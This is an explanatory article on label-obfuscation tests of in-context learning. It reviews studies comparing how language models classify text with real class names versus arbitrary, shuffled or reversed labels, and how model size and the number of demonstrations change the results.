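# Do language models classify by the meaning of class names or by the examples in the prompt? Label-obfuscation tests and their limits

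## What are the two ways a model can classify a text from a prompt?

Label obfuscation is a test of how large language models classify text. An experimenter replaces every class name in a prompt containing labelled examples with a label whose meaning is unrelated to the task, then measures how the model's accuracy changes. For example, "Refund request" might become "Class 7", or "positive" might become "foo". The test exists because a model can reach a correct label in two ways. It can rely on what the class names mean or on the examples, which show which texts get which label.

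### Classifying without training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, when an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on a very large body of text. To make such a model classify, researchers used to train it further on thousands of labelled texts for the one task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explored at length a way to skip this further training. The user writes the task into the prompt, and the model's continuation is the answer.

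In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Each example, a text together with its label, is a demonstration. The query is the unlabelled text the model must classify, and it usually comes last. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, because that was how many fitted into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once. A prompt with several demonstrations is called "few-shot", and one with an instruction but no demonstrations is called "zero-shot".

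There is more than one way to get a label out of the model. The experimenter can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each candidate label as the next piece of text and take the highest. Or the model can write freely while a program looks for the first valid label in what it wrote, which is how Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, classified political texts. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, write the comparison of probabilities as a formula. With no demonstrations, the predicted label is

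$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} P(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the query and $C$ is the set of candidate labels. With $k$ demonstrations it is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

In the zero-shot formula, the model can link a text to a label only through what it learned in pretraining. After a cheerful review and the word "Sentiment:", "positive" is a more likely continuation than "negative" because people write that way. The label prior is this tendency, learned in pretraining, to favor certain answers based on the meaning of the class names. The few-shot formula adds $k$ pairs that demonstrate a label mapping, which is the rule for which texts get which label.

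### Why high accuracy does not settle the matter

Adding demonstrations does not take the label prior away. The class names are still in the prompt, and they still mean what they meant. So a model with a few-shot prompt can, as Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, put it, mostly use its prior knowledge of the names and copy only the format of the demonstrations. It can also learn the mapping, or do some of both. In an ordinary prompt the names are sensible and the demonstrations are correct, so all of these routes lead to the same label. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, point out that conventional evaluation therefore cannot distinguish them. (They add a further source, written definitions of the classes.)

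Comparing accuracy with and without demonstrations also fails to show which way a model is using, because demonstrations supply more than a mapping from texts to labels. Min and colleagues separate four things in them: the pairing of texts with labels, the kind of text to expect, the set of possible labels, and the format of a text followed by a label. A model that ignored the pairing could still gain from the other three. The current debate began largely with their finding that random labels in the demonstrations barely reduced accuracy.

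Early practice, if anything, made it easier for models to rely on prior knowledge. For tasks with two classes, Brown and colleagues deliberately chose meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 0 and 1. That is sensible for getting a high score, but it doesn't help show whether the score comes from the meaning of the names or from the examples in the prompt.

### One example in four prompts

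In this example, a model sorts hotel reviews by sentiment from a prompt with four demonstrations, in this order: "The room was spotless", "Nobody answered the phone", "Breakfast was a delight", "The shower ran cold". The query is "The bed was wonderfully soft", and its correct label is "positive". The table shows four ways of labelling the demonstrations, with the review texts, their order and the format unchanged.

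| Prompt | Labels on the four demonstrations | What remains | What the change removes | Answer from the prior alone | Answer from the mapping alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | positive, negative, positive, negative | Meaningful names and a correct mapping | Nothing | positive | positive |
| Arbitrary labels | foo, bar, foo, bar | A correct mapping | The meaning of the names | A guess between foo and bar | foo |
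| Shuffled labels | negative, negative, positive, positive | Meaningful names | The mapping | positive | A guess between positive and negative |
| Reversed labels | negative, positive, negative, positive | Meaningful names and a consistent mapping | The agreement between names and mapping | positive | negative |

Label obfuscation replaces the class names in a prompt with arbitrary labels. The replacement has to be consistent, with every "positive" becoming "foo" and every "negative" becoming "bar", so that the demonstrations still show a correct rule. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses a similar prompt and points out that nothing in pretraining taught the model that "foo" means a pleasant evening. The model has to learn how to use "foo" correctly from the prompt. Enumerated labels ("Class 1", "Class 2") are one kind of arbitrary label, but even a bare digit may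 not be perfectly neutral. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports that "0" leans towards "negative", so the study randomly reassigned symbols to classes for every prompt.

Class names also indicate what the task is. When the classes are named "foo" and "bar", the four hotel reviews fit a rule about sentiment, but they fit equally well a rule that sentences containing the word "was" get "foo". The name "positive" would rule out the rule about "was". Without it, the model has to infer that the task is sentiment from the demonstrations and from what it learned in training about how people sort reviews.

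Reversed labels use the real class names but exchange them consistently. Two names can only be exchanged one way, but with more classes the experimenter needs a rule for which class gets which name. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) rotates the names for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so that "entailment" becomes "neutral", "neutral" becomes "contradiction", and "contradiction" becomes "entailment". A demonstration $(x_i, y_i)$ turns into $(x_i, \phi(y_i))$, where $\phi$ is a permutation of the class names. Label obfuscation has the same form, except that $\phi$ maps each name to a symbol outside the original set.

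Shuffling has no such $\phi$, because the experimenter draws each demonstration's label at random from the real names, regardless of the text. With two equally likely names and four demonstrations, two labels are correct on average. All four are correct in one draw out of sixteen, and all four are wrong in another one out of sixteen, which makes the shuffled prompt identical to the reversed one. A single shuffled prompt is therefore weak evidence, and the comparison only makes sense as an average over many draws.

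The scores are easy to predict for two classes of equal size. Suppose the prior alone gives the right answer for a share $a$ of the queries, and the mapping alone gives the right answer for a share $m$.

| Prompt | Accuracy from the prior alone | Accuracy from the mapping alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | $a$ | $m$ |
| Arbitrary labels | 1/2 | $m$ |
| Shuffled labels | $a$ | 1/2 |
| Reversed labels | $a$ | $1 - m$ |

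The value $1 - m$ comes from how answers are scored. With arbitrary labels, the experimenter translates the answer key, so "foo" counts as correct for a positive review. With reversed labels, the experimenter keeps the original key, so a model that follows the demonstrations is marked wrong. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model with 80% accuracy on ordinary prompts, which would score 20% under full reversal if it flipped every answer. They therefore read a score below 50% as a sign that the demonstrations have overridden the class names.

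These cases are idealised. A real model can use both sources and weigh them differently from one query to the next. A score near one half under reversed labels could mean that the model follows the prior and the mapping about equally often, or that the contradiction makes it guess.

### Task recognition and task learning

Much of the literature describes the same contrast in terms of tasks, with a pair of names from Pan and colleagues. Task recognition means identifying a task already known from pretraining and applying that knowledge. Task learning means picking up a new label mapping from the demonstrations. They give recognition an exact form. If a model only recognises the task, then

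$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

On the left side of the equation, the model sees which label belongs to each text. On the right, it sees the same texts and labels, but not how they are paired. The equation holds when losing the pairing doesn't change the model's answer. Even unpaired, film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough to identify the task as sentiment classification, which the model can then do using what it learned in pretraining. Task learning, by contrast, requires the pairing. Pan and colleagues therefore use shuffled labels to measure task recognition and arbitrary labels to measure task learning, and they take ordinary prompts to involve both.

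The terms "task recognition" and "task learning" correspond only roughly to using the class names and using the demonstrations, respectively.

Recognition can depend heavily on demonstrations, because they supply both the texts and the labels on the right-hand side of the formula. A model might do badly with no demonstrations and well with sixteen, yet still be using only recognition, if it just needed to see the kind of text and the set of labels.

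Task learning can depend heavily on pretraining. To get the foo/bar prompt right, a model only has to notice that the demonstrations divide along a distinction it can already make, between pleasant and unpleasant hotel stays, and then attach "foo" to one side and "bar" to the other. This counts as task learning under the formula, since only the pairs show which symbol goes where. But the model learns just one binary choice from them and relies mostly on a concept it already had. Pan and colleagues concede something close to this in their limitations, where they say that models may map patterns in the demonstrations onto concepts from pretraining, which one could consider an advanced form of task recognition.

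Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference in a mathematical model whose tasks are simple linear functions. Pretraining provides a prior over groups of tasks, and the demonstrations are evidence that updates it. A few demonstrations mainly shift weight towards one familiar group, which they call task retrieval. With many demonstrations, the estimate of the task moves away from the centre of any familiar group, which they call task learning. Both start from the pretrained prior, but the evidence moves the model further from it in task learning. Brown and colleagues had suggested a similar spectrum in 2020, from tasks the model saw in the same form during pretraining to skills it learns entirely from the prompt.

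Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, define task recognition differently, as recognising the set of candidate labels. By their definition, a model that answers only "foo" or "bar" has recognised the task, even if it picks between the two at random. This would not count as task recognition under Pan and colleagues' definition, because the model has applied no knowledge of sentiment.

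The word "learning" is similarly ambiguous. Min and colleagues distinguish a strict sense, capturing the correspondence between texts and labels, from a broad one that also includes adapting to the format and the kind of text. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that in-context learning need not involve learning a new task, although practitioners often use the term as if it did.

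### Why the answer matters to someone who uses the labels

Often it matters little whether a model uses the class name or the examples. If a company uses "refund request" in its ordinary sense, a model that classifies by the class name will work well. Problems arise when a category differs from the ordinary meaning of its name.

Halterman and Keith compare two political science projects that both code events as protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue. The CAMEO event ontology, a coding scheme for political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A model that follows its own sense of the word "protest" cannot classify these rallies correctly for both projects.

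Researchers often give the model little more than the name of a concept. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, found 27 papers in eight leading journals that used language models to measure social concepts, with 50 measurement tasks among them. In 29 of those tasks, the researchers gave the concept only as a word or short phrase, as in a prompt that asked whether a post was "offensive" without defining the term. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, calls this condition definitional opacity, meaning that the model relies on whatever it already associates with the name, and the researcher cannot tell what that is.

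A researcher who follows the CAMEO rule can add demonstrations to the prompt, in this case a few supportive rallies labeled "not a protest". This works only if the model uses the mapping, and overall accuracy is a poor way to check whether it does. Suppose that supportive rallies make up 5% of the texts. A model that ignores the demonstrations and relies on the everyday meaning of "protest" could mislabel every supportive rally and still score 95% by getting all the other texts right. Its protest counts would then be too high, especially where such rallies were common. Pita makes the general point that agreement with human coders shows reliability, not validity.

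## How is the enumerated-label test run, and what did it find?

Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau ran the enumerated-label test on tasks with dozens of classes in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023). They replaced the class names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on, assigning the numbers at random. They said they wanted to separate the model's use of prior knowledge from its use of the texts and labels in the prompt.

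Milios and colleagues ran the test as part of a study with the more practical goal of making in-context learning work with many classes. Prompts ordinarily included at least one demonstration of every class, so 64 or 150 classes soon filled the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. The researchers built a system that shows the model only the demonstrations most relevant to each query. They then ran ablations, experiments that remove or damage one part of a system to see how much it contributes, partly to check Min and colleagues' finding that random labels do little harm.

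### From a pool of examples to a label

The system starts with a pool that holds the same number of labelled examples for every class, either 5 or 10. With 64 classes and 10 examples each, the pool holds 640 texts, far more than one prompt could hold.

A second, much smaller model picks out the examples most similar to the query. This retriever, a Sentence-BERT model with 110 million weights, turns a text $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$, called its embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The similarity between the query $q$ and an example $x$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

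$$\text{sim}(q, x) = \frac{e(q) \cdot e(x)}{\lVert e(q) \rVert \, \lVert e(x) \rVert}$$

The $M$ examples with the highest similarity become the demonstrations. For most of the scores on intent detection (described below), $M$ was 20. In other runs, the researchers added examples until the prompt was full, at about 110 user requests or 70 Reddit comments. The retriever compares only the texts, so renaming the classes does not change which examples it picks.

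Each demonstration in the prompt has one line for the text and one for the class. In one example from the paper, the text is "What can I do if my card still hasn't arrived after 2 weeks?" and the class is `card_arrival`. The query comes at the end, with its class left blank. The prompt shows only some of the classes, because all the demonstrations are neighbours of the query. A prompt with 50 demonstrations contains 15 or more classes, according to *Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Milios, 2024), a master's thesis that gives a longer account of the same study.

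The demonstrations are ordered from least to most similar to the query, so the closest match comes right before it. This order beat the reverse on every dataset. For OPT-13B, the weakest model in the comparison, it raised accuracy on banking questions from 73.6% to 85.7%. For LLaMA-65B, the gain was under three percentage points.

The model then writes its answer freely, and the retriever picks the class name nearest to it. Comparing the probabilities of all the candidate labels would have been slow, because most class names consist of several tokens and each name would need its own pass through the model. Few outputs failed to match a class name exactly, and fewer did as the prompt grew. With real names, but not with numbered labels, this step could even match a sensible answer to a class missing from the prompt.

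### The datasets, the models and their ordinary scores

Three of the four datasets are for intent detection, the task of working out what a user wants from a short request. HWU64 has 64 intents for a voice assistant, such as `weather_query` ("should i wear a hat today") and `qa_stock` ("is i. b. m. up today"). BANKING77 sorts questions to a bank into 77 intents, many of them similar. CLINC150 has 150 intents from ten domains, including travel and small talk.

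The fourth dataset, GoEmotions, consists of 58,000 Reddit comments that human raters sorted into 27 emotions or "neutral", according to *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024). Milios and colleagues kept only the comments with exactly one label, about 85% of the total. The categories overlap, and some of the raters' choices are debatable. For example, the raters labeled "I really relate to this" as approval, while LLaMA-2-70B, one of the language models in the study, labeled it realization.

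The language models were OPT, LLaMA and LLaMA-2, three families from Meta that were recent in 2023. They ranged from 7 billion to 175 billion weights. They also differed in how much text they had seen in pretraining: 180 billion tokens for OPT, 1 to 1.4 trillion for LLaMA and 2 trillion for LLaMA-2. None had the further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. (In the thesis, Milios also tried a chat version of LLaMA-2-7B with real class names, and it scored two to four points lower than the plain version.)

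For comparison, the study included a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses the retriever without a language model and gives the query the label of the most similar example in the pool. Two other baselines train on the pool. One adds small trainable modules to a language model called DeBERTa, and the other, SetFit, trains the retriever further and puts a classifier on top.

The table shows scores with real class names and 10 examples per class in the pool. Intent detection is scored by accuracy and GoEmotions by macro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses into a score for each class and then averages those scores, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

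| Method | BANKING77 | HWU64 | CLINC150 | GoEmotions, with "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | 85.4 | 75.5 | 84.8 | 8.4 |
| SetFit | 84.5 | 83.4 | 90.7 | 27.8 |
| DeBERTa | 88.4 | 86.9 | 95.1 | 25.4 |
| OPT-13B | 85.7 | 83.6 | 89.2 | not reported |
| OPT-175B | 86.1 | 84.9 | 93.1 | not reported |
| LLaMA-7B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 91.7 | 24.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 90.7 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 25.6 |
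| LLaMA-2-70B | 90.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 | 25.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, longer prompt | 92.1 | 91.7 | 98.2 | 29.1 |

On intent detection, the best language model beat both trained baselines without fine-tuning. The results were closer on GoEmotions, where the "neutral" label was a particular problem. In one run, "neutral" was among the three most frequent labels in the retrieved examples for only 9% of the 1,605 test comments with that label. Without the neutral class, LLaMA-2-70B scored 37.8, compared with 34.7 for SetFit and 11.0 for the nearest-neighbour classifier.

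The nearest-neighbour scores help interpret the ablations because they measure how much can be predicted from the retrieved examples alone. On HWU64, copying the label of the most similar request gives the right answer three times out of four. On GoEmotions, copying is nearly useless, probably because two comments can share a topic but express different emotions.

The language models did more than repeat the nearest neighbour's label. When Milios and colleagues trained the retriever on the HWU64 examples, the nearest-neighbour classifier gained 7.6 points, but LLaMA-7B gained less than half a point.

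### Three ways of damaging the demonstrations

The researchers ran three ablations on GoEmotions and a fresh random split of HWU64. The table shows what each ablation does to one HWU64 demonstration. The number 41 is arbitrary.

| Condition | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "should i wear a hat today" | `weather_query` |
| Obfuscated | "should i wear a hat today" | Class 41 |
| Resampled | A different request from the same class | `weather_query` |
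| Shuffled | "should i wear a hat today" | A label from elsewhere in the prompt, such as `qa_stock` |

The paper presents the results as charts without exact figures, so they establish directions and rough sizes only.

On HWU64, every model lost accuracy when numbers replaced the class names. Accuracy still rose with more demonstrations in the prompt, and the curve had much the same shape as with real names but started lower. A model that relied on the names alone would not have gained from more demonstrations once the names were gone. So the models were using the pairs of texts and labels in some way, though copying labels from similar requests could also produce such a rise.

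On GoEmotions, obfuscation reduced accuracy much more. Adding demonstrations still helped, even at the longest prompt length, but did not make up for the loss. Based on the nearest-neighbour scores, this may be because the most similar comments rarely share the query's emotion, so labelling them "Class 3" and "Class 19" gives the model little information about the correct label. The word "gratitude" lets the model use what it has already learned about thanking people.

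The resampled-examples ablation tests whether the demonstrations have to resemble the query. It replaces each retrieved text with another from the same class, so the prompt keeps the same labels at the same frequencies. Accuracy fell on HWU64. A model that only picked the most common label in the prompt, or only chose among the prompt's labels by the meaning of their names, would do equally well after resampling. Milios and colleagues therefore concluded that the models were doing more than this.

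On GoEmotions, resampling changed almost nothing. This fits the explanation above, since the original neighbours had not been very informative to begin with.

In the shuffled-label test, the researchers keep the real class names but reassign them at random among the retrieved demonstrations. On HWU64, this lowered accuracy the most of the three tests, and the loss grew with the number of demonstrations. Shuffling also lowered accuracy on GoEmotions. These results are evidence against generalizing Min and colleagues' finding, because the pairing of texts and labels clearly mattered on these tasks.

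Even with shuffled labels, accuracy on HWU64 stayed well above the 1.6% expected from guessing among 64 classes, at every prompt length. Milios and colleagues suggest that the models' knowledge of the class names may explain this. Label counts may also explain it, because shuffling keeps the same retrieved labels in the prompt, and the correct label is often the most common one. A model that always gave the most common label would score the same before and after shuffling. They also found some evidence that such counts matter. With real, unshuffled labels, giving every class in the prompt an equal number of demonstrations lowered LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy in all cases.

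Shuffling within the retrieved set also leaves some demonstrations correct. If class $c$ supplies a share $p_c$ of the demonstrations, the expected share with a correct label after shuffling is

$$\sum_c p_c^2$$

If a prompt has 20 demonstrations, ten from one class and five from each of two others, shuffling their labels leaves an average of 37.5% correctly labeled. Shuffling is therefore a milder test than drawing labels at random from all 64 names.

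Shuffling hurt larger models more than smaller ones. Following Wei and colleagues, the researchers explain that a larger model is influenced more by the mapping in the prompt, even a scrambled one. But the two models they name when discussing the HWU64 ablations, OPT-175B and LLaMA-7B, differ in family and amount of pretraining text as well as in size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

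### What the researchers concluded

Milios and colleagues concluded that meaningful names help a great deal in intent detection but are not indispensable, since models can also do the task when numbers replace the names. For GoEmotions, they call the names integral to performance. Overall, they conclude that models use the names, the pairing of texts with labels, and the similarity of the demonstrations to the query, and that how much they use each depends on the dataset.

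They present this as contrary to work that had questioned whether models learn anything from demonstrations. But in the later thesis, Milios writes that the shuffled-label result from the same experiment can be seen as confirming Min and colleagues, because the models stayed above chance and so must still have been using prior knowledge.

The paper lists several limitations. The main intent-detection scores come from a single existing selection of examples for each dataset, which the researchers used to compare their results with earlier work. The ablations used a different selection for HWU64, but ordinary accuracy was very similar on both selections and the models ranked in the same order, which is some reassurance. Limited computing power kept the number of runs to three. All the texts were in English.

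### Later tests with exact figures

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) measured the loss in a later experiment. Their paper, *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, studies whether models can learn from feedback on their own answers. For comparison, they also tested ordinary in-context learning with as many correct demonstrations as the prompt could hold, usually around 2,000, once with real class names and once with names made of the word "label" and a number.

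Long prompts made retrieval unnecessary, and the model could produce only valid labels, so no matching step was needed. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small models from 2024. NLU comes from the same source as HWU64. In TREC, the model sorts questions by the type of answer they call for.

| Dataset | Classes | Llama, real names | Llama, numbered | Qwen, real names | Qwen, numbered |
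|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 77 | 84.6 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 94.4 | 88.6 | 96.0 | 90.2 |
| NLU | 68 | 84.4 | 75.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| TREC | 6 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 76.0 | 61.2 | 81.2 | 57.4 |

Each score is based on 500 test queries, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. On the three intent datasets, the models lost about 2 to 9 points, and both kept most of their accuracy. This is the same direction as the 2023 HWU64 result, but this test used newer models and no retriever.

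TREC and TREC-fine are useful to compare because they come from the same collection of questions. TREC sorts them into six broad types, such as "entity", and TREC-fine splits those into 50 narrow ones, such as "entity vehicle". Numbered labels caused no measurable drop in scores with six classes, but with 50 they lowered Llama's score by 15 points and Qwen's by 24.

*Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) found a similar contrast when it used Mistral-7B, an older small model, to identify and categorise posts that advertise illegal goods and services. When the model only had to separate illicit posts from benign ones, abstract labels such as "A" and "B" did poorly with fewer than 16 demonstrations but caught up with the real names from 32 onwards. When it had to choose among 13 classes, such as gambling and counterfeit goods, abstract labels stayed well behind at every prompt length. Wu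 and colleagues suggest that real names give the model existing concepts that help it tell many similar categories apart, while with abstract labels it has to learn from the prompt which category each label stands for.

More classes also mean fewer demonstrations of each class in a prompt of a given length, which could produce the same pattern. In the experiment by Monea and colleagues, a full prompt of numbered labels for Llama could hold about 420 demonstrations per class on TREC, 50 on TREC-fine and 17 on CLINC150. But the loss on CLINC150 was less than 6 points, so the average number of demonstrations per class cannot be the whole explanation.

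## How do model size, number of examples and training change the result?

The tests with dozens of classes compare only a few models, so they give little evidence about why one model loses more accuracy than another. Two studies from 2023 measured how the accuracy loss changes with model size and the number of demonstrations, on tasks with only a few classes. Both found that larger models lose less accuracy. As Wei and colleagues note, Rong (2021) had already tested arbitrary labels in *Extrapolating to Unnatural Language Processing with GPT-3's In-Context Learning*, replacing class names with non-alphanumeric characters.

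### Larger models lose less

Wei and colleagues replaced the class names in seven datasets with short words such as "foo" and "bar". The tasks were sentiment in reviews (SST-2), sentiment in financial text (FP), subjective versus objective sentences (SUBJ), hate speech (ETHOS), duplicate questions (QQP), textual entailment (RTE) and question types (TREC). TREC has six classes, so they used six words for it, including "Iff" and "Ket". They tested 100 queries per dataset, normally with 16 demonstrations per class, and selected new demonstrations for each query.

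The OpenAI models tested were GPT-3, in four sizes from about 350 million to 175 billion weights, and two later families, InstructGPT and Codex, whose sizes are not public. The Google models were PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with extra training on instructions. The three PaLM models had the same training data and procedure, so comparing them shows the effect of size most clearly.

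In the InstructGPT, Codex and PaLM families, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when "foo" and "bar" replaced the real class names, and the largest models lost very little. Wei and colleagues concluded that small models depend mainly on the meaning of the names, while large ones can learn the mapping from the demonstrations. They also tried digits, letters and the names of fruit with the largest Codex model, and found no consistent difference from the real names.

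The size a model needed depended on the task. On SST-2, TREC, SUBJ and FP, even small models beat random guessing with few demonstrations. RTE, an entailment task, was much harder. With 8 demonstrations per class, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B stayed around chance, and only PaLM-540B did well. (Prompts with 16 entailment demonstrations per class were too long for PaLM.) On hate speech, PaLM's accuracy jumped at a smaller size, between 8 and 62 billion weights. The two smaller Codex models were near chance on both RTE and hate speech, while the largest scored above 80%.

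With only 100 queries per dataset, these results are good for large differences and poor for small ones. For a model that is guessing between two labels, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

so a score anywhere from 40% to 60% on one dataset is compatible with chance. An average over all seven datasets has a standard error of about two points.

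GPT-3's largest model, davinci, doesn't fit the pattern. It has 175 billion weights, yet on many tasks it lost more accuracy than the smaller GPT-3 models did. Wei and colleagues count it as a "small" model because it behaves like one. That makes the claim about size harder to refute, since a large model that fails the test can be reclassified as small. The later OpenAI models that passed were also trained differently, and their sizes are unknown, so training may explain part of the apparent effect of size.

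Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They gave the models lists of whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, labelled by whether a weighted sum of the numbers was above or below a hidden threshold. Neither the labels nor the inputs had any everyday meaning that could help. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by at most 9. But the three PaLM models, tested with up to 8 numbers, did about equally well despite their very different sizes, so something other than size separated the models on this task. No model beat a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier.

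### What a good score on foo and bar can hide

A small model can score well with arbitrary labels and still have learned something narrow. Wei and colleagues tested four InstructGPT models on sentiment classification with arbitrary labels. The demonstrations and queries came from the same dataset in the first test and from different datasets in the second. The second dataset, Rotten Tomatoes, also contains reviews sorted by sentiment. The table gives accuracy in percent, with models in order of assumed size.

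| Demonstrations | Queries | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |

The smallest model dropped from 80% to roughly chance, although positive reviews still got one word and negative reviews the other. The two larger models hardly changed. The smallest model may have associated "foo" and "bar" with features of one dataset, such as its typical phrasing, rather than with sentiment.

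Even the largest models needed coherent input texts. When the researchers replaced every word of the inputs with another word from the same prompt, the accuracy of PaLM-540B and the largest Codex model fell to chance on almost every dataset. Good performance with arbitrary labels therefore still depends on recognising a distinction in the texts, and does not mean that a model can learn just any mapping from 32 demonstrations.

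The wording around the demonstrations also affected accuracy, at least for small models. The standard prompt marked each text "Input" and each label "Output". Using more informative words, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", lowered the smallest Codex model's accuracy with arbitrary labels on all three datasets tested, but had little effect on the largest model. Wei and colleagues suggest that task-related words may lead a small model to rely on its prior knowledge, which doesn't help it choose between labels such as "foo" and "bar".

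### Arbitrary labels improve with scale, shuffled labels do not

Pan and colleagues covered more datasets, 16 in all, on sentiment, toxicity, topic or stance, and entailment or paraphrase. They also tested models with public weights, which Wei and colleagues had not. Their models were four sizes of GPT-3, LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion weights, and OPT from 350 million to 66 billion. They compared three conditions:

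- GOLD prompts have real class names and correct labels.
- RANDOM prompts have real class names drawn at random for each demonstration, so these are shuffled labels.
- ABSTRACT prompts have correct labels in the form of numbers, letters or symbols, and no wording that describes the task.

RANDOM accuracy stayed almost the same regardless of model size or number of demonstrations. With only 8 demonstrations, it was already about 10 points above chance in the smallest GPT-3 model and about 5 points above in the smallest OPT model. ABSTRACT accuracy rose with both model size and number of demonstrations. It was mostly below RANDOM accuracy in small models or with few demonstrations, but well above it in the largest models with 32 demonstrations.

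Pan and colleagues take this as evidence for two separate abilities. Task recognition, which they measure with RANDOM, is present in small models and doesn't grow much. Task learning, which they measure with ABSTRACT, appears as models get larger. The result also helps explain why Min and colleagues found that random labels do little harm. Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models of at most 13 billion weights and 16 demonstrations, where the gap between GOLD and RANDOM is small. The gap widens in larger models because performance improves with GOLD but not with RANDOM.

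GOLD and ABSTRACT prompts differ in more than their labels, however. GOLD prompts had ordinary wording, such as a statement that the sentiment is positive, and ABSTRACT prompts had none. The gap between them therefore reflects the loss of both the names and the wording, which makes it harder to tell how much the names alone contribute. This is less of a problem for the trend across model sizes, because the researchers used the same kinds of prompt for every size.

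The largest OPT model and davinci matched their GOLD accuracy with 16 arbitrarily labelled demonstrations. LLaMA-65B improved but did not reach its GOLD accuracy. The davinci result is hard to reconcile with the heavy losses that Wei and colleagues report for the same model, especially as Wei and colleagues' prompts had more demonstrations. The two studies used different datasets, wording and labels (Pan and colleagues used numbers for their main results), so we can't tell which difference is responsible. The discrepancy is a reason not to assign a model a single "loss from arbitrary labels".

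On davinci and OPT-66B, number and letter labels did consistently better than symbols such as "@" and "#", although all three followed the same upward trend. Pan and colleagues suggest that numbers and letters are more natural labels because they are more common in pretraining text.

As in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the task. GPT-3's ABSTRACT accuracy rose steeply with model size on sentiment but much less on entailment. An entailment label depends on the relation between two sentences, and the labels "0" and "1" don't indicate that this relation matters. A difference in sentiment is probably easier to notice from the texts alone.

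### More demonstrations help, but not equally

More demonstrations reduce the accuracy lost when labels are arbitrary, and large models benefit more. In the three model families where Wei and colleagues tested this, each increase in the number of demonstrations raised accuracy with arbitrary labels more for large models than for small ones. Pan and colleagues found that their smaller models scored about the same with 32 arbitrarily labelled demonstrations as with 8.

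How many demonstrations are enough depends on the number of classes. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on illicit advertising, accuracy in the two-class task leveled off at around 16 to 32 demonstrations, even with real names, while in the 13-class task it was still rising at 128. Accuracy with arbitrary labels never reached accuracy with real names there, but it might have with more demonstrations.

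Wu and colleagues also removed the labels from the demonstrations. The model then did worse than with no demonstrations, and it labelled far more harmless posts as illicit. The example texts alone did not help, so any gain from demonstrations with arbitrary labels depended on the labels being present.

Most experiments compare only real class names with meaningless ones. Marinescu, Cho and Oermann (2025), in *On the relationship between the choice of representation and in-context learning*, tested labels between these extremes. They wanted to separate the starting accuracy that a set of labels gives a model from the improvement that demonstrations add. They used 1,000 synthetic sentences, each expressing one of five emotions, and also ran a version with three emotions.

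An algorithm chooses labels of graded quality. It starts with a random word for each class, then goes through the vocabulary, replacing one label at a time with whichever word most raises the model's probability of the correct labels on a small set of sentences. It stops when no replacement helps. Using more sentences produces better labels. With 10 sentences, the algorithm fits accidental features of those sentences, and for the largest model it produced "biomedical", "malware" and "cloudy". With 40 it found "panic", "rage" and "Cheers", and with 70 it found "fear", "angry" and "happy".

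The researchers then ran ordinary in-context learning with each set of labels and up to 40 demonstrations on Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights. With no demonstrations, accuracy on the three-class task ranged from 33% (chance) to 87%. Demonstrations mostly raised accuracy but largely preserved the ranking of the label sets.

Label sets that started between 40% and 60%, such as "medically", "offending" and "celebrations", improved the most, sometimes by 15 to 25 points. Sets close to the natural names had little room to improve, and the best one for the 70-billion-parameter model went from 84% to 87%. Sets that started near chance often gained very little, especially in the five-class task, where the curves for the two smaller models stayed flat if they started below 40%. The largest model was more flexible, and one of its sets improved greatly from 35%.

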